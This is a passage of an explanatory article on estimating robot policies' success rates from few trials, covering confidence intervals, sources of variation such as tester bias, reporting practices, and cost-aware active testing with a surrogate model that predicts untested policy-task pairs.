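# Predicting What Robot Policies Can Do from Limited Trials

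## What a few trials reveal about a robot policy, and what full testing would cost

A robot policy is a program that computes a robot's movements many times a second from camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and often a written instruction. Engineers once wrote these programs by hand, but in most current research the policy is a neural network, usually trained to imitate recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. Some of these networks, called vision-language-action models, build on a model already trained on images and text so that they can follow instructions in ordinary language.

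Researchers can't tell from a network's weights which tasks it will manage, so they have to lay out the objects, start the robot and watch. A laboratory with a handful of policies and a few dozen tasks soon has more combinations than it has time to test. Some researchers now try to use the results of a few trials to predict the rest.

### One task on a table

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, studied a single task, meaning a job with a stated success criterion. A small robot arm must pick up a green felt ball and drop it into a basket within 30 seconds, while two red balls lie nearby as distractors. A ball still in the gripper when time runs out counts as a failure. A trial (many papers write "rollout" or "episode") is one attempt by one policy from one starting arrangement. Cowling tested every policy on the same ten arrangements of the three balls.

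A policy's success rate can mean either the share of trials that succeeded in a test, such as 37 of 40 for a policy called ACT after 100 demonstrations, or the unknown share that would succeed if such trials continued forever. Most of the difficulty in testing robots comes from the gap between the two.

A yes-or-no result also omits how far the policy got. Cowling recorded which of four stages each trial reached (started moving, reached the ball, carried it, delivered it) and found that SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, never started moving in 47% of its trials. That is a different defect from a fumbled grasp, though both count as failures. A progress score gives credit for partial completion. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), an online service for testing policies on real arms, divides "opening the drawer" into ten points: two when the arm reaches the drawer,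 three when the gripper turns towards the handle, four when the drawer is open and one when the arm returns to its original position. Success rates and progress scores can differ substantially. In the real-world part of *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark of 18 physical tasks, the best policy succeeded in 12.8% of trials and had a progress score of 22.9 out of 100.

### The table of policies and tasks

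Picture a table with a row for each policy and a column for each task. Each cell is a policy-task pair, and an evaluator would like to write a success rate in every one. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) filled such a table for seven policies and twelve tasks, with about 30 trials in each cell and 2,518 in all. Part of it looks like this, in per cent:

| Policy | Hand a cube from arm to arm | Open a lamp door | Take a tool out of its box | Unclip a cable | Clip a cable in |
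|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86 | 23 | 13 | 70 | 0 |
| π0 | 47 | 7 | 10 | 47 | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy | 13 | 73 | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| ACT | 0 | 0 | 27 | 60 | 0 |

π0.5 has the highest average over all twelve tasks, at 47.6%, while Diffusion Policy averages 26.7%. But π0.5 is not the best policy for opening lamp doors, so the average is not a reliable guide to individual tasks. The results still follow some patterns. π0.5 does well on most tasks, and every policy failed at clipping the cable in. Without such patterns, nobody could use the known results to predict how a policy would do on a task it hasn't been tested on.

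Testing ten policies on 50 tasks, with 30 trials of each policy on each task, takes 15,000 trials. At 90 seconds per trial, that is 375 hours, or more than nine 40-hour weeks with no pauses between trials.

*VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a careful evaluation takes. Its benchmark puts a low-cost arm inside a photographer's light box and gives it up to 90 seconds for tasks such as putting bread on a plate or folding a towel in half. Of the 90 starting scenes, 50 resemble the training demonstrations and 40 change colours, objects or the number of repetitions. Each of seven models attempted every scene once. With setup runs and a partial repeat on a second copy of the rig, the evaluation took over 800 trials and over 20 hours.

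Each model's success rate on a task comes from five trials, so it can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Each trial uses a different variant of the scene, ranging from an easy one to a hard one with extra objects in view. Huang and colleagues say they ran each variant once because of time and physical constraints. Running all seven models 30 times on each of the 18 tasks (ten familiar and eight altered) would have taken 3,780 trials and about 95 hours.

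### Resets, scene changes and new checkpoints

The 375 hours cover only the time the robot is working, not the time someone spends putting everything back between trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that version control can't restore a robot's surroundings the way it restores a program, so how well the reset is done and how much work it takes become part of the experiment. In the light box, the operator watches live video laid over a reference picture and nudges the objects until the two match.

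The operator time needed depends on the set-up. At the low end, *ArmnetBench* estimated afterwards, without timing it, that resetting and scoring took about ten seconds of an operator's attention per trial, with one person minding three robot stations at once. At that rate, the 15,000 trials in the imagined table would take nearly 42 hours of attention. Cowling ran 1,340 trials over 17 days, or about 80 a day, and at that pace the table would take more than six months. *R2S-Eval* (2026) added up operator time for six policies and found that it grew roughly linearly with the number of tasks and with the trials per task.

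Machines can do some of the resetting. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes AutoEval, which learns a second policy to reset the scene and a classifier to judge success for each task. This is feasible because its tasks have a single step. Most real-robot benchmarks still have a person present during testing.

Moving to a different task costs more than a reset. The tester has to fetch other objects, change fixtures and perhaps go to another robot, and this expense is the switching cost. It pushes testers to finish a whole column before starting the next. (Active testing, which chooses each next trial by how much it should teach, has to weigh switching cost too.)

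Developers save many versions of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and each one worth testing adds a row to the imagined table. Filling that row takes 1,500 trials, or 37.5 hours. Earlier results may sometimes still roughly hold, but training choices can change them substantially. Cowling adapted π0.5 to the green-ball task in two ways, using the same starting weights and demonstrations. One version succeeded in 4 of 110 trials and the other in 130 of 200. *CLIFT* (2026), which repeatedly fine-tunes a humanoid robot's policy, runs 100 trials per task in every cycle.

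### What seven successes in ten say

If a policy succeeds in seven of ten trials, its observed success rate is 70%. A confidence interval shows how far the long-run rate might be from that figure.

Call the unknown long-run rate $p$, and assume that every trial succeeds with this same probability and that no trial affects another. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, keeps every value of $p$ under which the observed result would not be too surprising. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which seven or more successes would turn up only 2.5% of the time. Its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which seven or fewer would turn up only 2.5% of the time:

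$$\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{10}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025.$$

The solutions are success rates of roughly 35% and 93%, so the policy that produced this result could fail about two times in three or only about one time in fifteen.

The "95%" means that if many testers built intervals this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that this policy's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 35% and 93%, because making that claim requires a prior belief about $p$ as well as the data.

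The exact interval errs on the wide side. Many robotics papers use the Wilson interval, which Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, also adopts. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95%, its two ends are

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(s+\frac{z^2}{2}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\right).$$

If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 40% to 89%. For 21 successes in 30 trials the interval is 52% to 83%, and for 70 in 100 it is 60% to 78%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for policies that move objects from bin to bin, estimates that a margin of plus or minus five percentage points requires about 380 trials. For a table of 500 cells, that would be 190,000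 trials, or 4,750 hours at 1.5 minutes per trial.

Scores of zero call for the same caution. No policy in the *ArmnetBench* table clipped the cable in, but by Wilson's formula, 0 successes in 30 trials is compatible with a long-run success rate of up to 11%.

A policy's average result over many tasks is much more reliable than its result on a single task, because the average pools all the trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten trials per task, so it reports results over the whole benchmark. It recommends at least 100 trials per task for claims about individual tasks.

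### Why the same policy scores differently on another day

Part of the variation comes from the policy itself. Many policies sample movements from a learned distribution instead of computing one best movement, so two runs from the same start can diverge. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), taking the best of several sampled attempts raised one policy's success rate from 31% to 48%, which shows that the policy could produce successful movements that a single draw often missed. Cowling tested the same checkpoints twice on the same placements, and the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes in 10. Chance alone would produce a similar difference, about 1.8 successes on average between two sets of ten trials with a true success rate of 50%.

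The measured success rate also depends on how the scene is arranged and who arranges it. Yakefu and colleagues report that the rate can range from 0% to 100% for the same model, task and props. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks. Experienced testers, who had collected the training demonstrations, tried to reproduce the layouts from those demonstrations. Newcomers started after reading the instructions, and their results were unstable. The third group had built the models and wanted them to do well. Their placements looked random but shifted towards positions where the robot had already succeeded, and their scores were higher. Yakefu and colleagues call this the sweet-spot effect. Like the light-box team, they now have testers match each scene to a reference image.

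*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example from shirt folding. Two policies scored 72% and 80% over the same five starting arrangements. Both succeeded every time on three of the arrangements and mostly failed on a fourth. A tester who happened to give one policy the easy starts and the other the hard ones would have reported a large difference between them.

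The laboratory later reorganised its space. Before that, one of the two policies had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on four of these arrangements. Afterwards, it succeeded in 0 of 8 on the same four. If its long-run success rate were still 65%, all eight trials would fail about twice in every ten thousand sets of eight. Something in the room had changed, and this was detectable only because the trials repeated the same starting arrangements. Arkhangelskiy reports a case where the cause is known. The completion rate of one policy, NVIDIA's GR00T, differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the camera and the bin were on the same side or on opposite sides.

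After each trial, a person has to decide whether the robot succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a trial in which a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, wavered over the table with the empty cup, put it down and knocked it over. Of three co-authors who watched, two called the trial a failure and one a success. A written rubric reduces such disagreements but doesn't eliminate them. For *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 1,000 simulated trials of mobile robots and agreed with the first on 95.4%. At that rate, two annotators would disagree on one or two trials in a set of thirty. Graded scores aren't necessarily less reliable. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts rated robot trials from 1 to 10, and each expert's ordering correlated at 0.91, on average, with the consensus of the others.

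The binomial interval accounts for only some of this. It describes chance variation among independent trials with the same success probability, but not the effects of a moved camera or a tester's habits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that trials can be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or one continuous run. Thirty correlated trials usually give less information than thirty independent ones, in which case the interval should be wider than the one the formula gives.

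### What researchers report

In 2024 Kress-Gazit and colleagues, at Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, complained that robotics papers commonly gave a success rate with little or nothing about the number of trials, the starting conditions or what counted as success. They recommended writing a detailed success criterion beforehand and having someone other than its author do the scoring, because that exposes ambiguities. They also recommended matching the starting scenes and, when comparing policies, interleaving the trials within one session without telling the evaluator which policy is running. They advised keeping the people who recorded the demonstrations out of the evaluation, since those people know how to arrange a table so that the robot does well. They wanted researchers to publish the counts, an analysis of the uncertainty and a description of the failures.

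They also asked for a rubric of yes-or-no questions about parts of the task, which is more useful for improving a policy than the overall success rate because it shows where the policy fails. In their own data, one policy for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials (17%). It picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23, but nearly always failed at lifting the pancake.

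Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 include an experiment on a real robot, and 19 of those don't report the number of trials. Among papers that give a count per cell, the most common is 10 and the median is 15. About two thirds of the papers from 2025 onwards give some count, up from three fifths of earlier papers, but the counts have not grown. Papers also define success differently, so their success rates don't measure the same thing. One paper on grasping requires the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation.

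Arkhangelskiy reviewed 13 well-known papers from 2023 to 2025 on vision-language-action models and related policies, and found that they usually report 10 to 20 trials per condition and never give a confidence interval. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives 10 to 60 trials as the usual range in robot manipulation. Some authors know this is a problem but still omit the intervals. *NoTVLA* (2025) leaves them out to keep its tables compact and calls its 20-trial results on real robots sanity checks.

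Better reporting takes almost no extra work once the trials are done. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives the trial count and Wilson interval for each real-robot result. On a gear-assembly task, its method succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (interval 66% to 93%), and the best rival succeeded in 11 of 30 (22% to 55%). Thirty trials were enough to distinguish the two methods because the gap was so large.

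### Four reasons to test

People run robot trials for at least four different purposes, and the number of trials they need depends on the purpose.

One is the success rate of a single policy on a single task. The intervals above are appropriate for estimating it, provided the trials sample the starting arrangements fairly and the conditions stay the same. Yakefu and colleagues call the second requirement stability, meaning that the same model should get about the same result when tested again.

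Ranking policies is in one respect easier than estimating each one's success rate, because a condition such as dim light may lower every rate without changing the order. But the policies must be treated equally, which Yakefu and colleagues call fairness. They propose that the tester set up the scene before a policy is chosen at random, and not know which policy is running, so that the tester can't deliberately favour one when placing objects. The number of trials needed still depends on how close the policies are, and close pairs require hundreds.

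A developer may care more about where the policy fails than about either figure. Finding out requires trials that vary the positions, objects and lighting, with those conditions recorded each time. In *ArmnetBench* the operators shuffled the objects before every trial but did not record where they put them, so the 2,518 trials cannot show whether a policy fails at the left edge of the table. It also helps to record how a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray, which succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 trials but would need different repairs. The first mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it early. The second picked it up all 20 times, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or set the bar down somewhere else.

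Small samples are least useful for the last aim, guaranteeing how a policy will perform in use. After thirty successes in thirty trials, the exact 95% interval for the success rate still reaches down to 88%, or about one failure in nine. Showing that failures are rare takes far more trials. Even a narrow interval holds only for conditions like those of the test. Any difference between the conditions tested and those met in use is a distribution shift, and reorganising a laboratory was enough to reduce one policy's successes from 13 in 20 trials to 0 in 8. A success rate also doesn't measure how failures affect the robot's surroundings. In *RoboDojo*'s real-world trials, a policy called DM0 had a success rate of zero, as would an arm that never moved, but DM0 often moved so erratically that it needed close watching or a safety intervention.

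## Choosing which policy and task to test next

A policy that can pick up an apple can probably pick up an orange from the same spot, so a trial with the apple also gives some evidence about the orange. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to testing several policies on many tasks. After every few trials, a small statistical model predicts the results for every pair of policy and task, including untested pairs. The procedure then picks the pair for which a few more trials should give the most information for the effort they take.

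Researchers call this active testing, by analogy with active learning, in which a program chooses the training examples that a person should label next. Outside robotics, *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports estimates of a language model's average loss with errors typically 25% to 50% lower than those from randomly chosen test examples. The order of tests matters more for robots than for language models, because switching between different robot tests takes extra work, which Anwar and colleagues include in their calculation.

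Because robots' results vary so much from trial to trial, the model predicts a distribution of outcomes for each combination of policy and task, rather than only an average. The results of policy $\pi_i$ on task $T_j$ come from an unknown distribution $P_{ij}$, which the model estimates with a distribution $Q_{ij}$ that has parameters $\theta_{ij}$. For yes-or-no results, $\theta_{ij}$ is the success probability. The procedure uses only the outcomes of trials, so it needs no access to a policy's weights and would work equally well on a program that an engineer wrote by hand.

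### A model for the untested cells

The surrogate model makes these predictions from two lists of numbers, called embeddings, one for the task and one for the policy. Tasks with similar embeddings tend to get similar predictions, so the choice of embedding determines which test results influence each prediction.

For tasks, Anwar and colleagues start from the written instruction. A small language model, MiniLMv2, turns the text into a vector, and a standard compression method (principal component analysis) reduces it to 32 numbers. They found that these vectors depended too much on nouns. "Open the drawer" landed closer to "close the drawer" than to "open the door", in effect, although the movements have less in common. So they extract the verbs, embed them separately and give them four fifths of the weight:

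$$e_{T}=0.8\,e^{\text{verb}}_{T}+0.2\,e^{\text{task}}_{T}+0.1\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Two tasks with the same verb now differ only in the term with weight 0.2 and the noise $\varepsilon$. Many task embeddings were almost identical, and adding this slight random shift helped the network tell them apart.

Policies have no such description. Nobody knows before testing which policies will behave alike, so each one gets a fixed random vector as an identifier. The surrogate can still learn from the results that a particular vector is associated with frequent failure.

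A small neural network of the plainest kind, a multilayer perceptron, takes both embeddings and outputs the parameters of the distribution. If the tester records success or failure, the output is a single probability $p$, and the network trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. If the tester records a progress score or a reward, the network outputs a mixture of two Gaussian bell curves,

$$Q_{ij}(x)=p_1\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+p_2\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_2,\sigma_2),\qquad p_1+p_2=1,$$

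and training adjusts the weights, centres and widths to make the observed scores as probable as possible. The reason for two curves is that robots often either fail completely or get a reasonable way through the task. A single curve fitted to such results would have its peak in the middle, where few trials end.

### How much another trial would teach

A good rule for choosing trials has to distinguish between two reasons the surrogate might predict a 50% success rate in a cell. The policy may actually succeed half the time, in which case more trials will give mixed results and the prediction will stay near 50%. Or there may be too little evidence to tell whether the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, in which case a few trials would settle the matter.

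Anwar and colleagues do this with expected information gain. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no result with success probability $p$ it is

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and zero when the result is certain. Let $x$ be the outcome of the next trial and $\theta$ the unknown parameters. The quantity of interest is how much, on average, seeing $x$ would reduce the uncertainty about $\theta$, or $H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid x)$. That is awkward to compute directly, but the joint uncertainty about $x$ and $\theta$ can be split up in either order:

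$$H(\theta)+H(x\mid\theta)=H(x)+H(\theta\mid x).$$

Rearranging gives $H(\theta)-H(\theta\mid x)=H(x)-H(x\mid\theta)$, and the right-hand side involves only the uncertainty of a single trial's result. For one cell of the table, the gain is therefore

$$I(\pi_i,T_j)=H[Q_{ij}]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[H[Q_{ij}\mid\theta]\big],$$

the total entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if $\theta$ were known. This formula goes by the name BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because it is large when plausible versions of the model disagree.

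If ten plausible versions of the surrogate all predict $p=0.5$ for a cell, the total entropy and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9 for another cell, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit. But each version's prediction is fairly certain, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Only the second cell is worth testing, because the versions' predictions differ there, even though both cells have the same predicted success rate.

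Anwar and colleagues train one network and use dropout to get ten different predictions from it for each cell. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, so each selection gives a slightly different prediction. Monte Carlo dropout, a well-known method for estimating uncertainty, uses dropout during both training and prediction, but this variant uses it only during prediction. The spread of the ten predictions then depends on how sensitive the trained network is to losing units, which need not match how uncertain a tester should be given the evidence. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the Bayesian optimisation community has tested this variant rigorously.

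The entropy of the two-curve output generally has no exact formula. The method approximates it by dividing the range of outcomes into 25 bins and using the share of the distribution in each.

### Charging for scene changes

Information gain alone would send the tester back and forth between tasks, since the most informative cell is often in another column. The cost-aware score divides the gain by a term that grows with the switching cost:

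$$a(\pi_i,T_j,T_{\text{current}})=\frac{I(\pi_i,T_j)}{\lambda\,c_{\text{switch}}(T_{\text{current}},T_j)+1}.$$

The tester sets $\lambda$ to control how heavily the score penalizes switching tasks. With $\lambda=0$, the score equals the information gain. Staying on the current task gives the same result, because there is no switching penalty and the denominator is 1.

Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the most informative cell in the table has a gain of 0.30 but requires a scene change that costs 5 units. Its score is $0.30/(0.5\times5+1)=0.086$. Another cell, on the task already set up, has a gain of only 0.12 but scores 0.12, so the tester stays on the current task. A task at that distance needs at least 3.5 times the gain to justify the move. The decision depends heavily on $\lambda$, because the two cells tie at $\lambda=0.3$ and the tester moves at lower values.

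Anwar and colleagues assigned costs by rule, without timing anyone changing a scene. A trial costs 0.5 units, and a change adds 1, 2 or 3 units depending on its kind, as much as two to six trials. Switching to another policy costs nothing, because it usually only means loading different software.

The whole procedure looks like this for a table of 4 policies and 29 tasks, which has 116 cells:

1. Pick one task at random and run each policy on it three times, for 12 trials in all.
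2. Train the surrogate on the outcomes.
3. Draw ten dropout predictions for each of the 116 cells and compute every cell's cost-aware score.
4. Nine times in ten, choose the cell with the highest score. Otherwise choose a cell at random, in case the surrogate is confidently wrong about some part of the table.
5. Run three trials in the chosen cell, add the outcomes to the data, train the surrogate further and return to step 3.

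In preliminary experiments, three trials per visit worked better for the resources used than other numbers did. Three trials alone leave the success rate uncertain. Even if all three succeed, its Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%. The procedure therefore depends on the surrogate to combine these results with those from related cells.

Another version chooses whole tasks. It adds up the scores of all the policies on each task, picks the task with the highest total, and runs every policy on it three times. This is closer to how laboratories already work.

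### Four tables of old results

Anwar and colleagues tested the procedure on existing tables of results rather than on a robot. They hid the results and revealed an outcome each time the procedure selected a trial.

| Source of the results | Policies | Tasks | Outcome | Trials needed for three per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER (real robot) | 5 | 81 | progress score | 1,215 |
| OpenVLA (two real robots) | 4 | 29 | success or failure | 348 |
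| MetaWorld policies (simulated) | 10 | 50 | success, or reward from 0 to 1 | 1,500 |
| MetaWorld checkpoints (simulated) | 11 | 50 | success, or reward from 0 to 1 | 1,650 |

HAMSTER and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models, and the real-robot results come from the papers that introduced them. Anwar and colleagues trained ten policies for MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. These policies differ in network size and in how much noise corrupts the robot's state. They also trained another policy and kept 11 checkpoints saved during its training.

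The data have weaknesses. The HAMSTER evaluation ran each policy on each task only once. Anwar and colleagues treat that single score as the centre of a bell curve with a fixed width, so the variation between repeated trials in this replay is assumed rather than measured. For OpenVLA, they counted partial successes as failures. MetaWorld is the best measured of the sources, with 100 recorded attempts per policy and task pair according to the main text (the appendix gives 50), but its policies are variants of one another and don't come from competing laboratories.

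### Better averages, much the same distributions

Anwar and colleagues compared six ways of choosing trials. Three pick individual cells, either at random, by information gain or by the cost-aware score, and the other three pick whole tasks in the same ways. They ran each for 1,500 trials with three random seeds. That many trials is enough to put three in every cell of three of the four tables, so the early part of each run is likely to be most relevant to a tester with a small budget.

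They scored the predictions in two ways. One is the error in the mean, the absolute difference between the surrogate's predicted average for a cell and the average of all recorded results there. On this measure, the methods based on information gain clearly did better than random choice and often reached the same accuracy with less testing effort.

The other measure is the average log-likelihood, which reflects how much probability the predicted distributions gave to the outcomes that occurred. Most of the improvement disappeared on this measure. Choosing by information gain was only slightly better than choosing at random, and it had no consistent advantage per unit of cost over picking a random task and running every policy on it. The cost-aware score kept a larger lead for success rates on the ten MetaWorld policies, but not on the other tables. Anwar and colleagues conclude that learning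 the full distribution remains hard, especially early on, when there is little data.

This may be because log-likelihood penalizes overconfidence and the error in the mean does not. The two measures can differ in this way even for yes-or-no results, where the mean determines the whole distribution. If a cell's true success rate is 10%, predictions of 1% and 19% are both wrong by nine percentage points, but their average log-likelihoods (in natural logarithms) are −0.47 and −0.36, respectively. The best possible value is −0.33. A surrogate could therefore be closer to the true rates on average and still score worse on log-likelihood because it was too sure of failure in a few cells.

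The difference matters more for progress scores, because a policy that always gets halfway through a task has the same mean as one that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing. The mean may be enough for someone choosing between checkpoints, but someone deciding whether to put a robot in a kitchen needs to know how often it fails outright. Active selection did little to improve predictions of that failure rate.

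Picking whole tasks generally worked better than picking single cells on HAMSTER and OpenVLA, but on MetaWorld, picking single cells with the cost-aware score usually gave the lower error in the mean. Anwar and colleagues think the number of policies explains this. Testing every policy on one task takes 12 trials with OpenVLA's four policies but 30 with MetaWorld's ten, and many of those 30 may add little information. However, picking single cells requires changing tasks more often.

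The surrogate and its embeddings were useful even without clever selection of trials. In one demonstration on MetaWorld, Anwar and colleagues chose cells at random and stopped after 750 trials, when they had sampled 250 of the 500 cells. Early in the run, the predicted average rewards were all near the overall average, but by the end the predicted table looked much like the true one.

In the abstract of their 2025 Conference on Robot Learning paper, Anwar and colleagues report "a 50% reduction in estimates of the mean performance given a fixed cost budget", presumably meaning a reduction in the error of those estimates. The results section of the February 2025 preprint version doesn't include this figure. It plots error against cost for six combinations of table and outcome, and describes the advantage in words. The conference abstract doesn't specify the table, budget or rival method behind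 the 50%, all of which affect it.

The figure also doesn't translate directly into trials saved. With plain averaging, halving the error takes about four times as many trials, so it is a bigger improvement than halving the effort needed to reach a given error. The preprint supports the weaker claim that active selection estimates means better than random selection for the same effort, by an amount that varies from table to table.

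### Do similar tasks have similar results?

All of this assumes that results on one task help predict results on others, and that the wording of the instructions indicates which others. To test this assumption separately, Anwar and colleagues varied only the embeddings. They chose trials the same way each time, picking a random task and running every policy on it three times, and measured the log-likelihood over 750 trials.

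They compared four kinds of task embedding. The first was random, so it carried no information about task similarity. The second came from the plain instruction, and the third was the version with extra weight on verbs. The fourth, which they call "optimal", was trained on the complete table of results, including the ones the surrogate then had to predict. No tester could have it in advance, but it estimates how well the surrogate could do if it had accurate information about which tasks are similar.

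The learned embeddings consistently did best, followed by the verb-weighted, plain-language and random embeddings. Language therefore helps, but the gap between it and the learned embeddings shows that tasks share features that their descriptions leave out. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be in the image of the scene at the start of a trial, which their surrogate never receives. For example, an instruction to pick up a mug is the same whether the mug stands alone or behind a row of bottles.

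How much language helped also depended on the set of tasks. It helped most on HAMSTER, where many tasks repeat an action with a different object, such as picking up the milk or picking up the shrimp. On OpenVLA, whose tasks don't fall into such clear groups, the embeddings performed nearly equally well. A laboratory can expect more from this method if its tasks are mostly variations on a few movements than if they were chosen to be as different as possible.

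A surrogate of this kind would probably predict similar results for two tasks in *ArmnetBench*, "unclip a cable" and "clip a cable in", because their wording is so similar. In fact, π0.5 usually managed the first and never the second. A few trials would correct the prediction, but the procedure might never run them, because it assigns low information gain to cells where the surrogate's uncertainty is low. The main protection is that one choice in ten is random, but in a table of 500 cells, random choices take a long time to reach any particular cell.

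Learned policy embeddings, however, did no better than random tags when trained on all the results. This was true even for the MetaWorld checkpoints, where Anwar and colleagues had expected the most shared structure because preliminary experiments suggested that a few patterns explained much of that table. They suggest that there may be less overlap to find among policies, since the tables have only 4 to 11 policies but 29 to 81 tasks, or that the training of the learned embeddings may have relied too heavily on the task side.

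With a random tag, the surrogate can still learn that some tasks are hard for every policy and that some policies are weak on every task. Extra information about which policies resemble each other did not help, but this doesn't show that the policies have nothing in common. Such information could help with hundreds of policies, or if it came from descriptions of their training data, which Anwar and colleagues propose as a future source of embeddings.

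Still, a new kind of policy may not follow the patterns in earlier policies' results. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes an evaluation on *RoboDojo* of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that controlled the robot without any pretrained motor policy. Its average success rate was 22.5%, about three points above that of the best public policy. It succeeded 60% of the time on the push_T task, where no public policy had exceeded 0.7%, but never on make_kong, where the best public policy reached 90%. A surrogate fitted to the public policies' results would have predicted, with some confidence, that GPT-6 Astra would fail at push_T too.

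### Problems a replay does not show

Replaying old results allows a fair comparison, because every method draws on the same table. It also keeps conditions fixed, whereas a real laboratory can change between tests. If somebody moved a camera after the procedure tested one cell and before it tested a related one three weeks later, the surrogate would model the resulting change as an effect of the task or the policy. The shirt-folding policy that stopped working after its laboratory reorganised the space shows how large such a shift can be. Repeating a familiar cell every few days would detect the shift, but the procedure's score for these repeats is low because a cell with a well-known result has almost no information gain.

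The procedure also looks only one step ahead, which Anwar and colleagues name as a weakness. A scene change can lower the cost of many later trials, but the score counts its full cost against the next experiment. In the earlier example, with $\lambda=0.5$ and a switching cost of 5, suppose ten policies are waiting to be tested, each with a gain of 0.30 bits on the distant task and 0.12 on the current one. If these gains held steady, running all ten on the distant task would yield 3.0 bits for 20 units of cost (15 for the trials and 5 for the move), or 0.15 bits per unit. Staying would yield 1.2 bits for 15 units, or 0.08 per unit. The score still favors staying, even though moving is clearly the better plan.

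Choosing whole tasks does not fix this. The distant task's summed score is $3.0/3.5=0.86$, compared with 1.2 for the current task, because the formula divides the total gain by the same 3.5 however many trials will follow the move. The gains on the current task would fall as results came in, and the tester would eventually leave, but a planner that considered sequences of experiments would leave sooner.

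The replays also assume that every trial takes the same time and labor, whatever the task or outcome. In practice, a failure can create extra work. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails at pouring and leaves someone to clean up the milk. A failed trial may also run until the time limit, while a successful one stops early. Estimating a trial's time and labor accurately would therefore require predicting how likely it is to fail, which the surrogate already does.

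The start of a test is the hardest part for any method of this type, a difficulty called the cold start. After the opening round, the surrogate has results for every policy but on only one task, so it has no evidence of how results vary between tasks, and its first choices depend largely on the network's random initialisation. With so little data, a neural network also tends to overfit, matching the few results exactly and making overconfident predictions everywhere else. Anwar and colleagues found that comparing several trained networks (an ensemble) and using a variational method both led to overfitting early on, while dropout at prediction time seemed to work better. That finding may not hold in other settings. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions of single tasks for one policy and got their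 best overall results from an ensemble, after starting with 30 random trials.

With random trials, the share of successes is a fair estimate of a policy's average success rate. With active testing it is not, because more of the trials come from cells where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. A policy that reliably succeeds at easy tasks will be tested mostly on the doubtful ones and look worse than it is. The tester has to use the surrogate's predictions instead, and these come without an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time. The accuracy of a predicted 80% in an untested cell depends on how closely that cell resembles the tested ones.

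The procedure also has no rule for when to stop. It chooses trials to learn about the whole table rather than to inform a particular decision, so much of the resulting information may be irrelevant to someone who only wants to find the best policy or the worst tasks. Anwar and colleagues say that each of those aims would need its own way of choosing trials. For ranking, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) assigns trials to the policies that are hardest to tell apart and limits the probability of a wrong order, which the surrogate's predictions cannot guarantee.

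## Mapping one policy's performance across object positions, table heights and camera views

A policy that picks up a block on the left of a table may fail when the same block is on the right. Liao and colleagues took one policy and one task at a time and predicted how the score changes with object position, table height and camera placement. The resulting map gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for each combination of these conditions.

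The policy was π0, fine-tuned on 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. It controlled a UR5e arm, using one camera on the wrist and another overlooking the scene. The three tasks were to pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, and put a green block in a pot after taking off the lid. Each trial received a progress score in half-point steps. In the pot task, for example, lifting the lid earned 2 points, holding the block earned 4.5, and dropping it in the pot earned the full 6.

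Liao and colleagues combined an 11 by 11 grid of object positions with three table heights an inch apart and three scene camera positions, giving 1,089 combinations. The arm could not reach all of them, which left 804 for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the pot task. The team ran each of these once. The 2,331 trials took about a minute each, including the reset, or roughly 39 hours in total. The team then replayed the records, as Anwar and colleagues had done, to see how well a tester could have reconstructed each task's map from 100 trials, about an eighth of that task's full set.

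### Estimating a score from nearby trials

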